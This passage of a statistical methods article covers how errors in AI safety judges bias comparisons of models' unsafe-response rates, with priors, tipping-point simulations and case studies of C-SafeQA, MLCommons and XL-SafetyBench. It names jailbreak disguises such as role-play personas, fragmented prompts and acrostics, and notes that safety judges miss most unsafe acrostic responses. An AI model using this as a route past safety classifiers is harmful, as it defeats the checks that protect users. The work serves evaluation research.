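The 1.4% is a share of the combinations, each counted once, and not a probability. A combination of 38% and 53% counts as much as one of 58% and 58%, even though the second is far more likely under the prior. The probability depends mainly on how closely the two sites' rates are related. If they are independent, Oakland's rate is at least 15 points lower in about 3% of draws. If their correlation is 0.8, this happens in about 0.001% of draws (author's calculation).

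Arinaminpathy and colleagues nevertheless consider such a difference plausible, because testing rates in the region ranged from 21% to 92% depending on the type of provider and the patients' age. A prior that fits this judgement would have to be wider than Beta(44, 32) or have a different centre for each site. They also used deliberately extreme priors to check how large a change in health insurance would be needed to explain the disagreement. Coverage would have had to rise from about 0% to 90% at one site and fall from about 90% to 0% at the other, which they considered unrealistic.

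### Setting a prior for a judge's errors

For each model, a tester needs one prior for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-positive rate (f), and must choose a centre, width, hard limits and shape for each prior. The tester must also decide how strongly the judge's rates on the two models are correlated.

The centre of a prior is its most likely value. If the tester has reason to think the judge errs more on one model, the priors for the two models should have different centres, and the tester should state the reason. In *Traditional Dietary Pattern Increases Risk of Prostate Cancer in Argentina*, the prior for specificity ran from 70% to 90% for men with cancer and from 75% to 100% for the controls, because illness might have distorted the patients' memories of what they ate.

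The width expresses how unsure the tester is. For a beta prior, it is helpful to think in counts: Beta(2, 98) has a mean of 2% and is about as informative as 2 false alarms in 100 harmless responses. Its 95% range runs from 0.25% to 5.5%. A tester who would rather state a centre x and a range from L to U can use the formulas in *Probabilistic bias analysis for exposure misclassification of household income by neighbourhood*, a study of Canadians with colorectal cancer:

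sd = (U − L) / (2 × 1.96)

α = x·(x(1 − x)/sd² − 1)  and  β = (1 − x)·(x(1 − x)/sd² − 1)

For a false-positive rate centred on 2% with a range from 0.5% to 4.5%, they give roughly Beta(3.7, 183).

Trying several priors is a useful check only if it varies the parameter that matters. *Cat exposure and asthma outcomes in a cohort of children* reports three priors for the sensitivity of the exposure record, centred on 30%, 50% and 60%, and the median odds ratio for asthma attacks was 0.89 or 0.90 each time. All three runs used the same prior for specificity, so the check doesn't test the effect of false positives, which matter most when harm is rare.

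The data set hard limits, because some error rates are incompatible with the judged rate. Corbin, Haslett and colleagues (2017) met such a limit in *A comparison of sensitivity-specificity imputation, direct imputation and fully Bayesian analysis*, when they deliberately added errors to the smoking records in a lung cancer study. Only sensitivities above 76% were compatible with the altered data, but under one of their priors 88% of the draws were at or below that value. They reset those draws to 77% instead of discarding them, which in effect replaced most of the prior with a single number.

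Four shapes are common. Triangular and trapezoidal priors give zero probability to anything beyond their end points, so no number of draws in the obesity analysis could have reached the actual 83%. A beta prior covers the whole range from 0% to 100%, with little probability far from the centre. The fourth is a normal distribution on the logit scale, where the logit of f is ln(f/(1 − f)). For small rates, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large on this scale as a rise from 2% to 4%, which suits a tester who thinks in ratios. A centre of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logit scale give a 95% range from about 0.5% to 7.4%.

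The shape of the prior can change the conclusion. In *Effect of alcohol consumption on breast cancer*, the conventional odds ratio was 1.05, with an interval from 0.57 to 1.91. The table gives the corrected results under three prior shapes. The logit-logistic distribution resembles a normal distribution on the logit scale but puts more probability on extreme values.

| Shape of the priors | Equal error | Unequal error, correlation 0.8 |
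|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 1.96 (1.20–6.01) | 1.93 (0.67–10.07) |
| Beta | 1.82 (1.20–3.38) | 2.99 (1.44–17.74) |
| Logit-logistic | 2.29 (1.23–11.84) | 3.65 (1.16–17.42) |

With unequal error, only the triangular priors, of the three shapes, give an interval that includes no association. When results depend this much on the shape of the priors, they are mostly determined by the priors. Even the equal-error results are doubtful, because the correction turned an interval centred near 1 into one that excludes 1, the problem that Greenland and Gustafson raised about the resin data.

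### The correlation between two models' error rates

The correlation has a larger effect on a comparison than any of these choices except the centres. If the judge's false-positive rate has the same prior on both models, with standard deviation s, and the two rates have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is

s·√(2(1 − ρ))

Beta(2, 98) has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The difference between two models' draws has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points if the draws are independent and about 0.9 if their correlation is 0.8. To produce correlated draws, a program draws two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ for model A and e, and sets z₂ = 0.8·z₁ + 0.6·e for model B. It then converts z₁ and z₂ to percentiles and takes the beta prior's value at each percentile.

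The next table applies this to the judged rates of 2% for A and 4% for B. It shows the share of usable draws in which B is no more harmful than A, with sensitivity set at 85% for both models and sampling error ignored (author's calculation).

| Prior for the false-positive rate | Independent draws | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 2% for both: Beta(2, 98) | 11% | 0.8% |
| Centred on 1% for both: Beta(2, 198) | 2.5% | under 0.1% |
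| Centred on 1% for A, Beta(2, 198), and 2% for B, Beta(4, 196) | 16% | 4% |

The first prior is a poor choice, because more than 40% of its draws would be impossible for a model with a judged rate of 2%. Under the second prior, B is almost certainly more harmful. Raising B's centre by one point, as a tester might if B's style seemed likely to confuse the judge, makes that result much less certain, even with a correlation of 0.8. A high correlation protects a comparison only from errors that the two models share, so testers still need to ask whether the judge treats one of them differently. They should report results for at least two correlations and for a prior with unequal centres. Johnson and colleagues likewise advise analysts to consider reporting results for both equal and unequal error.

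### Sources for the priors

Within the hard limits, the priors need evidence from outside the judged rates, and the best source is still validation labels from each model. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* takes its beta priors directly from counts. For sensitivity, the first parameter is the number of true cases that the measure caught and the second is the number it missed. A tester with few labels can add one to each count, which is equivalent to starting from a uniform prior. One false alarm among 50 harmless responses then gives Beta(2, 50), with a 95% range from 0.5% to 10.4% (author's calculation). The judged rates of 2% and 4% in the example above would rule out much of that range.

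Published audits of the same judge are the next best source. They can be wrong even when they agree, as in the obesity analysis, where five studies agreed on a sensitivity that was wrong for the larger of the two groups. An audit may also have used a different kind of content. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The judges gave broadly similar verdicts on prompts about violence and similar harms. On prompts that asked for help with automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the other judges and labelled most responses unsafe.

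Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the responses from English into five other languages. Haiku's safety verdicts on the different versions agreed 94% of the time for the violence group but only 80% for the advice group. The comparison has no correct labels, so it measures inconsistency, not error, but it suggests that a tester should widen a prior taken from an audit of violent content before using it for financial advice, or when one of the models tends to answer in another language.

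Expert judgement can supply priors when data are missing. *Unsafe Injection Is Associated with Higher HIV Testing after Bayesian Adjustment* based its beta priors on two specialists' 95% intervals for how common poor knowledge of HIV was among people who injected drugs safely and among those who did not. The study also elicited a risk ratio from the specialists and gave its logarithm a normal prior. Separate intervals for two groups don't show how the two values are correlated. A tester who consults people familiar with a judge should therefore also ask how the error rates are related, for example what false-positive rate they would expect on model B if the rate on model A were 3%.

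The easiest way to get evidence for a prior on unequal error is to rerun the judge with different instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to label six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The judged harm rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a shift of 24.2 points. Changes in surface wording alone produced shifts of up to 20.1 points. Yet GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points and MiniMax M2's by 4.2.

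Zhang's figures also show how far the judge's strictness carries over from one model to another. Across the 12 prompts, the judged rates of DeepSeek V3 had a correlation of 0.99 with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.12 with those of MiniMax M2. The gap between DeepSeek and Claude stayed between 8.5 and 15.7 points, while the gap between DeepSeek and MiniMax ranged from 12.7 to 37.0 (author's calculation). The usual default correlation of 0.8 would be too low for the first pair and far too high for the second.

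These shifts are not error rates, because Zhang had no human labels and so cannot say which prompt is the most accurate. A model's rate may barely move only because the model gives few borderline responses. Most of the movement came from requests for copyrighted text, for which the judged rate shifted by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Setting a prior 24 points wide for a test without copyright requests would make almost any comparison inconclusive. Testers would do better to run several wordings of the prompt on the two models they are comparing and see how far the gap between them moves. If it moves by more than the tipping point, they have a strong reason to collect labels before trusting the gap.

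### Predictive values as bias parameters

Greenland avoided impossible draws in the antibiotics study by putting the priors on predictive values. For a judge, these are the share of flagged responses that are harmful (the positive predictive value, PPV) and the share of unflagged responses that are harmless (the negative predictive value, NPV). The true harm rate then follows without any division by Youden's J:

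π = PPV·p + (1 − NPV)·(1 − p)

The vegetarian study compared people's descriptions of their own diets with records of what they had eaten. Both methods gave nearly the same odds ratio for depression (1.49 and 1.47), but the interval was 0.34 to 4.86 with sensitivity and specificity and 0.60 to 3.14 with predictive values.

As with the antibiotics figures, predictive values measured on one model may not apply to another with a different harm rate. With a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1% on both models, the judged rates of 2% for A and 4% for B imply true harm rates of 1.2% and 3.6%. Of the flagged responses, 51% are harmful for A and 76% for B. If a tester measured the predictive values on A and reused them for B, B's corrected harm rate would be 2.2%, and the gap would shrink from 2.4 points to 1.0 (author's calculation). Reusing predictive values makes the two models look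 more alike than they are because it assumes that a flagged response is equally likely to be harmful whichever model wrote it.

Corbin and colleagues had a related problem. To set predictive values without validation data, they had to assume a value for the association between smoking and lung cancer among women, which is part of what such a study is meant to estimate. When they assumed the correct sensitivity and specificity, the corrected odds ratio came out very close to whatever value they had assumed for the association. The vegetarian study did not have this problem, because almost every participant had supplied both measures and the predictive values came from the same people as the results.

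A tester can therefore use predictive values when experts have labelled random samples of flagged and unflagged responses from each model. Labels on flagged responses alone are not enough, even when very few unflagged responses are harmful. In the example, only 0.18% of A's unflagged responses are harmful, but those make up 18 of the 119 harmful responses among A's 10,000 responses.

### When the expert labels are wrong

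The labels used to estimate any of these parameters may contain mistakes. The vegetarian study used records of what people had eaten on one or two days as its reference, and counted anyone who reported no meat, poultry or seafood as vegetarian. Against this reference, people's own descriptions of their diet had a sensitivity of only 32%. Much of the shortfall may come from the reference, because a person can eat no meat for two days without being a vegetarian, as the study acknowledges. About 1.6% of the people who said they were not vegetarian reported no meat, and because that group is much larger, they outnumbered the self-described vegetarians who reported none by about two to one (author's calculation).

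The same thing happens when experts label rare harm. Suppose they catch every harmful response but also label 1% of harmless ones as harmful, and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. The judge in the running example then appears to have a sensitivity of 47% on A and 67% on B, although its true sensitivity is 85% on both (author's calculation). The experts' false alarms count as misses by the judge, and they make up a larger share of A's supposedly harmful responses because A has fewer real ones. The judge can thus appear to have differential error even when its error rates and the experts' are the same on both models. The measured false-positive rate stays at about 1% on both models, so it is more dependable here than the measured sensitivity.

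In *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026) tested software that looks for strokes on brain scans against a reference diagnosis based on radiologists' readings and later evidence. The software caught 119 of 201 strokes (59.2%) and raised two false alarms in 1,218 other scans. To allow for errors in the reference diagnosis, they then tried nine combinations of error rates for it. Six were impossible, and the other three raised the software's estimated sensitivity to between 59.6% and 72.8%.

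Halil and colleagues also ran a probabilistic version, with a prior centred on 92% sensitivity for the reference. Only 15 of the 50,000 draws were usable. If the reference missed 8% of strokes regardless of what the software found, it should have missed about ten of those that the software flagged, but only two of the software's 121 flags lacked confirmation. They concluded from this that the reference must catch more than about 98.3% of strokes, which is 119 divided by 121.

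That conclusion depends on the software and the reference making their mistakes independently. If a stroke is too faint for either to detect, it appears in the table as a healthy scan. The reference could then be much less accurate than 98.3% and still produce the same table. An AI judge and a human expert may likewise both overlook a harmful response that reads like ordinary advice. Comparing their labels cannot reveal this shared mistake, so a tester has to ask a more specialised expert to examine some of the responses that both passed.

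## Unsafe-response rates of four models on a Chinese safety benchmark

C-SafeQA, a Chinese safety benchmark published in September 2026, tests four language models, and tests seven AI judges on the models' responses. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, which makes a probabilistic bias analysis possible. But it pools these rates over the four models, so the differences in a judge's rates between models, which matter most in a comparison, have to come from a prior.

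### How the responses got their labels

Yang and colleagues wrote each of 269 "risk points" from an internal safety policy as a question and as a statement, giving 538 base prompts. They then disguised these prompts in 21 ways, such as wrapping them in role play, splitting the text into fragments, or asking for an acrostic, where the first characters of the lines spell the answer. Nine of the disguises can be applied only to statements, so there are 8,877 adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B each answered every prompt once.

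Three other AI models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) labelled each response safe, unsafe or disputed. When all three agreed, their shared label was used. Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the label. Three safety experts then checked a random 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one cases and 80% of the cases where all three models differed. The experts' labels replaced the models' labels in the cases they checked. Most of the reference labels came from AI models alone. Yang and colleagues left the 465 disputed responses out of the rates.

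| Model | Unsafe, base prompts | Unsafe, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.86% | 30.05% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.35% | 24.87% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.12% | 13.65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.93% | 11.68% |

The base rates correspond to 5 to 18 unsafe responses per model, too few for a useful comparison. The analysis below uses the adversarial prompts and treats the reference labels as correct until the end of the section.

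The seven judges differ widely on those prompts. Qwen3Guard appears twice because it can label a response "controversial", and a tester has to decide whether that counts as a flag.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard, controversial = unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 0.45 |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3Guard, controversial = safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 0.39 |
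| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 0.35 |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 0.20 |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 0.20 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | −0.25 |

The judges other than PolyGuard are 80% to 84% accurate, but a judge that never flagged anything would be 79.9% accurate, because 79.9% of the responses are safe (author's calculation). PolyGuard flags a larger share of safe responses than of unsafe ones. If its error rates were the same on every model, it would flag 66% of Qwen's responses and 61% of Kimi's, so Qwen, the safest model, would appear less safe than Kimi, the least safe (author's calculation).

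### Rebuilding the judged rates

YuFeng-XGuard has the highest J, so it serves as the judge here. Kimi has the highest unsafe rate and Qwen the lowest. If the judge cannot reliably separate these two, it is unlikely to separate the other pairs.

Yang and colleagues do not publish how many of each model's responses the judge flagged. The real counts could be computed from SparkShieldLab's *C-SafeQA* dataset, which contains every judge's output for every response, but only approved applicants can download it. The judged rates below are therefore reconstructions, which assume that the pooled error rates hold for both models, so that p = 0.1243 + 0.5109·π. This gives 27.8% for Kimi and 18.4% for Qwen, a judged gap of 9.4 points.

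The reconstructed rates simulate the situation of a tester who has a judge and its pooled error rates but no expert labels by model. Correcting both rates with the pooled error rates gives exactly the reference rates, 30.05% and 11.68%. The remaining question is how confident such a tester could be in that 18-point difference.

### Keeping shared prompts paired

Both models answered the same prompts, and a prompt that gets an unsafe response from one often gets one from the other. Acrostics that asked for a hidden answer, for example, produced unsafe responses 91% of the time on average across the four models. Treating the two sets of responses as independent samples therefore usually overstates the sampling error of the difference between the models' unsafe-response rates.

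To keep the pairing, a tester counts four kinds of prompt: the judge flags both responses, only Kimi's, only Qwen's, or neither. If b and c are the numbers of prompts on which it flags only one response, the variance of the gap between the judged rates is

(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n²

where n is the number of prompts. Prompts on which the two labels agree enter only through n.

The published tables do not report how many prompts had both, one or neither of the two models' responses flagged. The unsafe rates for the 21 disguises imply a correlation of about 0.2 between two models' reference labels. The same correlation between the judge's flags would give 762 prompts with both responses flagged, 1,704 with only Kimi's, 871 with only Qwen's and 5,540 with neither (author's calculation). The 95% interval for the judged gap would then be 8.3 to 10.5 points, compared with 8.2 to 10.6 if the samples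 were independent. Pairing narrows the interval only slightly because the correlation is low.

The prompts are also grouped by risk point, with 33 adversarial prompts for each, and a model that is weak on one risk point may fail many of its prompts. So a tester should resample whole risk points instead of single prompts. If the difference between the models' flags had a correlation of just 0.05 within a risk point, its standard error would be 1.6 times as large as if the prompts were independent (author's calculation). Outsiders cannot do this resampling because the released data omit the risk-point identifiers.

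### The simulation for two models

The original algorithm drew error rates for each group, and analysts usually correlated the draws. A large pooled validation set allows a more direct approach. The 35,043 labelled responses determine the judge's pooled sensitivity to within about 1.1 percentage points and its false-positive rate to within 0.4. They don't determine how the errors divide between the models, so the prior is placed on that division.

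The program draws a shift d from a normal distribution centred on zero. It adds half of d to the logits of the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on Kimi and subtracts half on Qwen, so both rates differ between the models by d on the logit scale. It splits the shift because putting it all on one model would make the result depend on which model the tester chose. When d is positive, the judge is stricter on Kimi, catching more of its unsafe responses and wrongly flagging more of its safe ones. A shift of d multiplies the odds of a flag by e^d, so d = 0.7 roughly doubles them.

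The tester has to choose only one number, the standard deviation of d, which the text below calls the width of the prior. In the pseudocode, `dirichlet` draws four shares that add up to one, centred on the observed counts, and `expit` turns a logit back into a probability.

```
repeat 100,000 times:
    both, only_K, only_Q, neither = dirichlet(762, 1704, 871, 5540)
    p_K = both + only_K
    p_Q = both + only_Q

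    s = logit(beta(4472, 2568))      # pooled sensitivity
    g = logit(beta(3481, 24522))     # pooled false-positive rate
    d = normal(0, width)             # shift between the models

    Se_K, f_K = expit(s + d/2), expit(g + d/2)
    Se_Q, f_Q = expit(s - d/2), expit(g - d/2)

    if p_K or p_Q lies outside its own (f, Se): discard the draw
    else:
        h_K = (p_K - f_K) / (Se_K - f_K)
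        h_Q = (p_Q - f_Q) / (Se_Q - f_Q)
        store h_K - h_Q and h_K / h_Q

report medians, 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles,
       share of stored draws with h_K < h_Q, share discarded
```

Sampling error is added to the judged rates before the correction, so dividing by J correctly enlarges it. The first two beta priors use the judge's counts on all four models, where it caught 4,472 unsafe responses and missed 2,568, and flagged 3,481 safe responses and passed 24,522. As a simplification, this treats the average of Kimi and Qwen as equal to the average of all four models.

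### Results and the tipping width

Because one shift moves all four error rates, the corrected difference falls steadily as d rises, and its percentiles can be calculated from those of the normal distribution. The table gives the values that a long run of the program would approach (author's calculation).

| Width of the prior | Kimi minus Qwen, points | Kimi divided by Qwen | Draws with Qwen worse | Draws discarded |
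|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal error) | 18 (16 to 21) | 2.6 (2.2 to 3.0) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 18 (8 to 29) | 2.6 (1.5 to 5.3) | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 18 (0 to 37) | 2.6 (1.0 to 12) | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 18 (−8 to 40) | 2.5 (0.7 to over 20) | 8% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 13 (−30 to 42) | 1.9 (0.1 to over 40) | 27% | 20% |

The simulation interval reaches zero at a prior width of about 0.35, which is the tipping point. At that width, the tester is 95% sure that the judge's odds of flagging comparable responses differ between the models by less than a factor of two. A tester who cannot be this sure has no firm evidence from the judge that Kimi is the less safe model, even though the uncorrected interval, 8.3 to 10.5 points, is far from zero.

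A shift of 0.70 removes the difference. The judge would then have a false-positive rate of 16.8% and a sensitivity of 71% on Kimi, and a false-positive rate of 9.1% and a sensitivity of 55% on Qwen. Both models would have a true unsafe rate of about 20%. Neither pair of error rates looks absurd.

The tipping line gives a combination of error rates that the tester must judge plausible or not. Stating the tipping point as a width has the advantage of also accounting for sampling error and the chance of smaller shifts, but the width depends on the form of the prior. The program uses the same shift for sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so their effects always add up. With separate, independent shifts, the effects would partly cancel and the tipping width would rise to about 0.48 (author's calculation).

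The other pairs of models are easier to overturn (author's calculation).

| Pair | True gap, points | Judged gap, points | Ratio of judge's odds that removes the gap | Tipping width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi and Qwen | 18.4 | 9.4 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek and MiniMax | 11.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| Kimi and DeepSeek | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax and Qwen | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 |

For MiniMax and Qwen, sampling error alone is enough to bring the interval to zero.

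Discarding draws distorts the results when the prior is wide. In the last row of the simulation table, the median falls from 18 points to 13, although the prior is still centred on equal error. Qwen's judged rate of 18.4% is close to the pooled false-positive rate, so the program mostly discards draws in which the judge is stricter on Qwen, which are the draws in which Kimi looks worst. The program also discards 20% of draws, which exceeds the 10% rule of thumb, so the tester should report a narrower prior or move to a full Bayesian analysis.

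### How far the judge's error rates may differ

Fiedler's figures for Mistral Large include two measured shifts of about 0.8 on the logit scale (author's calculation), one in its false-positive rate on engineering questions and one in its sensitivity on mathematics questions. Both are more than twice the tipping width for Kimi and Qwen, but they are only a rough guide because they concern the accuracy of answers, not their safety.

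A safety judge whose validation results are broken down by target model is a closer match. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares its automatic evaluator's labels with those of five experts on 600 responses from four models.

| Model | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64 of 85 (75%) | 4 of 87 (4.6%) |
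| Grok 4.3 | 124 of 161 (77%) | 2 of 67 (3.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | no harmful responses | 2 of 100 (2.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no harmful responses | 0 of 100 (0%) |

The rates for Gemini and Grok are close, and Timm and colleagues conclude that the evaluator's errors do not affect comparisons between models. This may well be right for their own comparisons, which involve very large differences, but the evidence is weak for smaller ones. The 95% interval for the shift from Gemini to Grok is −0.5 to 0.7 for sensitivity and −2.2 to 1.3 for the false-positive rate (author's calculation). Both intervals include a shift of 0.7, which is enough to equalise the unsafe-response rates of Kimi and Qwen.

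Timm and colleagues' review of their labels also favours the evaluator, because it covered only disagreements and so could lower the measured error but not raise it. After the first round, reviewers relabelled the 84 responses on which the evaluator and the human labeller disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts, and sided with the evaluator on 18. Nobody relabelled the 516 responses on which the two had agreed, although some of those labels may also have been wrong.

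### Acrostics and the judge's sensitivity on Qwen

All seven judges miss most unsafe acrostics in C-SafeQA, with sensitivity of at most 14% on one kind and 26% on the other. These two kinds account for 1,722 of the 7,040 unsafe responses (24%). Models that fail the other disguises at different rates will have different shares of acrostics among their unsafe responses, and a judge's sensitivity should be lower for models with a larger share.

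Kimi fails in many ways. For instance, 60% of its responses were unsafe when the prompt gave it a persona that ignores norms. Qwen resists such personas, but Yang and colleagues note that it remains vulnerable to acrostics. If every model failed the acrostics equally often, they would make up about 42% of Qwen's unsafe responses and 16% of Kimi's. If YuFeng-XGuard also does as well on acrostics as the best of the seven judges and is equally sensitive to both models' other unsafe responses, its overall sensitivity would be about 54% on Qwen and 68% on Kimi, a shift of 0.6 (author's calculation). This difference comes from the mix of unsafe responses, so the judge need not treat the two models differently.

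The judge would then exaggerate the gap. With those sensitivities and a false-positive rate of 12.4% on both models, the judged gap would be 11.9 points instead of 9.4, and correcting it with the pooled rates would give 23 points instead of the 18 from the reference labels (author's calculation). A tester who knew this would centre the prior for sensitivity above zero. It would be better to correct each disguise separately, since error rates within a disguise are more likely to carry over between models.

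The false-positive rate also depends on how the prompt is disguised. When the prompt asks the model to reassemble fragments, half the judges wrongly flag more than about 42% of safe responses, several times most judges' average. Chouldechova and colleagues expect such variation because some attacks use nonsense strings that confuse the model, and judges sometimes flag the garbled responses as successful attacks. Comparing two models attacked in different ways would therefore require a wider prior than comparing them on the same prompts.

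Given these figures, 0.5 seems a reasonable minimum width for Kimi and Qwen. At that width, the judge's labels alone would leave about an 8% chance that Qwen is the less safe model. Experts could do better by labelling about 75 randomly chosen adversarial responses from each model. If the unsafe-response rates are 30% and 12%, this would give the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference without any judge (author's calculation).

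### Validation labels that do not fit the comparison

The error rates for C-SafeQA come from the same responses as the models' unsafe rates, so the two are at least compatible on average. This is not always so. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests eight models with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. On 859 responses with human labels, its evaluator missed 16.4% of the violating responses and flagged 37.9% of the others. On the benchmark itself, it flagged only 11.08% of the responses to plain prompts and 18.65% of the responses to attacks, which would be impossible if the same error rates applied there.

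The Rogan-Gladen formula turns these into impossible true rates of −59% and −42% (author's calculation), and a simulation with priors centred on the validation figures would discard practically every draw. The validation figures therefore cannot apply to the benchmark. The validation responses came from 15 prompts, 10 attacks and 12 models, whereas the benchmark uses 264 prompts and eight models. MLCommons also reports that human labels varied more by the model that wrote the response than by annotator, and it plans to draw future labels from a wider set of models.

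MLCommons grades each model by dividing its judged rate by that of a reference model. The ratio is meant to absorb errors common to all models, but it does not cancel false alarms. For example, if the evaluator catches 83.6% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of non-violating responses from every model, a model with a true rate of 8% and a reference model with 2% would have judged rates of 15.9% and 11.5%. The ratio would be 1.4 instead of 4 (author's calculation), and the grade on the benchmark's scale would be "Good" instead of "Poor". MLCommons acknowledges that errors may vary between models and may not cancel, but ratios of judged rates need correcting even if the errors do not vary.

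### When each model has its own labels

A tester who has labels from both models can estimate the shift instead of assuming it. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, give a regression for this. Applied to a judge, it is

logit P(flag) = α₀ + α₁·X + α₂·Z + α₃·X·Z

where X is 1 for a harmful response and Z is 1 for a response from the second model. The shift in the false-positive rate is α₂, and the shift in sensitivity is α₂ + α₃. Using one shift for both, as in the program above, amounts to setting α₃ to zero. The regression also gives standard errors, which can take the place of the prior width.

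Goldstein and colleagues used a similar regression, which predicts the true outcome from the recorded one, to study hepatitis C at a health centre in the United States. Among 3,773 patients, the records listed the infection 1.73 times as often for non-White patients as for White patients (interval 1.00 to 2.98). Tests confirmed the recorded infection in 66% of non-White patients but only 38% of White patients, and the records also missed more infections among White patients. A record-level simulation with these rates lowered the ratio to a median of 1.03 (interval 0.59 to 1.86).

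That interval is too narrow because Goldstein and colleagues multiplied the validation data by 100 for the demonstration. Only 418 patients had validated results, too few to split by race. The multiplication shrinks the uncertainty about each error rate tenfold. Their analysis gives the 38% an interval of 36% to 40%, but the actual sample would give roughly 18% to 58% (author's calculation). Copying validation data adds no information, so a tester with few labels per model should accept the wide interval or combine the labels with a prior on the shift.

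Goldstein and colleagues also weighted each draw by the likelihood of its regression model, because discarding only the impossible draws treats the rest as equally plausible. The estimate hardly changed (1.04, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.97). They regard the weighting as a stopgap rather than a full Bayesian analysis.

Corrections for errors in AI-generated labels are also appearing outside safety testing. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026), which lists quantitative bias analysis among its keywords, used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in 5,018,079 police reports of road crashes in Texas. It reports 5,467 such crashes, with an interval from 5,306 to 5,577, using a Rogan-Gladen correction and a bootstrap, which resamples the data to measure uncertainty. People checked a sample of the model's answers to estimate its error rates, and its sensitivity of 0.999 and specificity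 of 1.000 leave little to correct. Much like the methods for one language model, this approach corrects a single count using measured error rates and does not need a prior on how the errors differ between two groups.

### Errors in the reference labels

Yang and colleagues base their published unsafe rates on reference labels produced mostly by AI models. They give no error rates for those labels, so a tipping point is the natural check. If the labels are perfect for Qwen and catch every unsafe response from Kimi, they would have to mark 20.8% of Kimi's safe responses as unsafe for labeling errors to explain the whole gap between the two models (author's calculation). Four strong models and a partial expert review are unlikely to make that many mistakes on one model and none on the other. The labels are therefore far better evidence that Kimi is less safe than Qwen on these prompts than YuFeng-XGuard's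 flags would be.

These unsafe-response rates do not settle the order of MiniMax and Qwen. The usual confidence interval for the two-point gap, 1.0 to 3.0 points, excludes zero, but the gap would disappear if 2.2% of MiniMax's safe responses had been wrongly labelled unsafe (author's calculation). Yang and colleagues warn that their review can miss mistakes that the labelling models share. Some labels also follow from debatable rules. For example, the policy counts a faithful translation of a sentence that praises smoking as unsafe, so a model that translates whatever it receives will have a higher unsafe rate than one that refuses or adds a warning. Whether that makes the model less safe depends on how harm is defined, and correcting for the judge's errors cannot settle that question.

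## Random label flips in a multi-country safety ranking

The simulation for Kimi and Qwen needed a prior on how the judge's errors differ between models. A simpler check is to flip some of the judge's labels at random, recompute the results and see whether the ranking changes. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for a safety benchmark covering ten countries.

The benchmark has 450 adversarial prompts for each country in its main language, many of them about local matters such as South Korean rental-deposit fraud. Ten leading models answered the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the responses. The average attack success rate ranged from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3.

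Choi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, flipping labels at rates based on the observed disagreement between the judge and human annotators. One setting doubled the error rates in five countries. The mean rank correlation with the original results was between 0.933 and 0.975, where 1 means an identical order. Choi and colleagues caution that the check does not rule out systematic bias in the judge.

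The paper gives no flip rates by model. Its human validation is also pooled across models, with GPT-5.2 agreeing with the annotators on 82.9% of 700 responses from seven countries. Even if all 700 came from the ten leading models, there would be only about 70 per model.

The rank correlation can also be high when two models are in the wrong order, which matters to someone choosing between them. In a list of ten models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation only to 0.988, and moving one model past three others lowers it to 0.927 (author's calculation).

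### Flipping the labels a second time

Suppose 200 of a model's 10,000 responses are harmful, a true rate of 2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The judge flags 170 harmful responses and 196 harmless ones, so the judged rate is 3.7%. A simulation that flips these labels at the same error rates removes 15% of the 366 flags, or 55, and adds flags to 2% of the other 9,634 responses, or 193. This moves the rate further from the truth, to 5.0%, whereas the correction formula returns the true rate of 2%.

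The labels already contain the judge's errors, and flipping labels adds a second set, which further shrinks the differences between models. If another model has a true rate of 4%, its judged rate is 5.3% and its rate after flipping is 6.4%. The gap between the models falls from 2.0 points to 1.7 after judging and 1.4 after flipping, because each round of errors multiplies it by Youden's J, which is 0.83 here.

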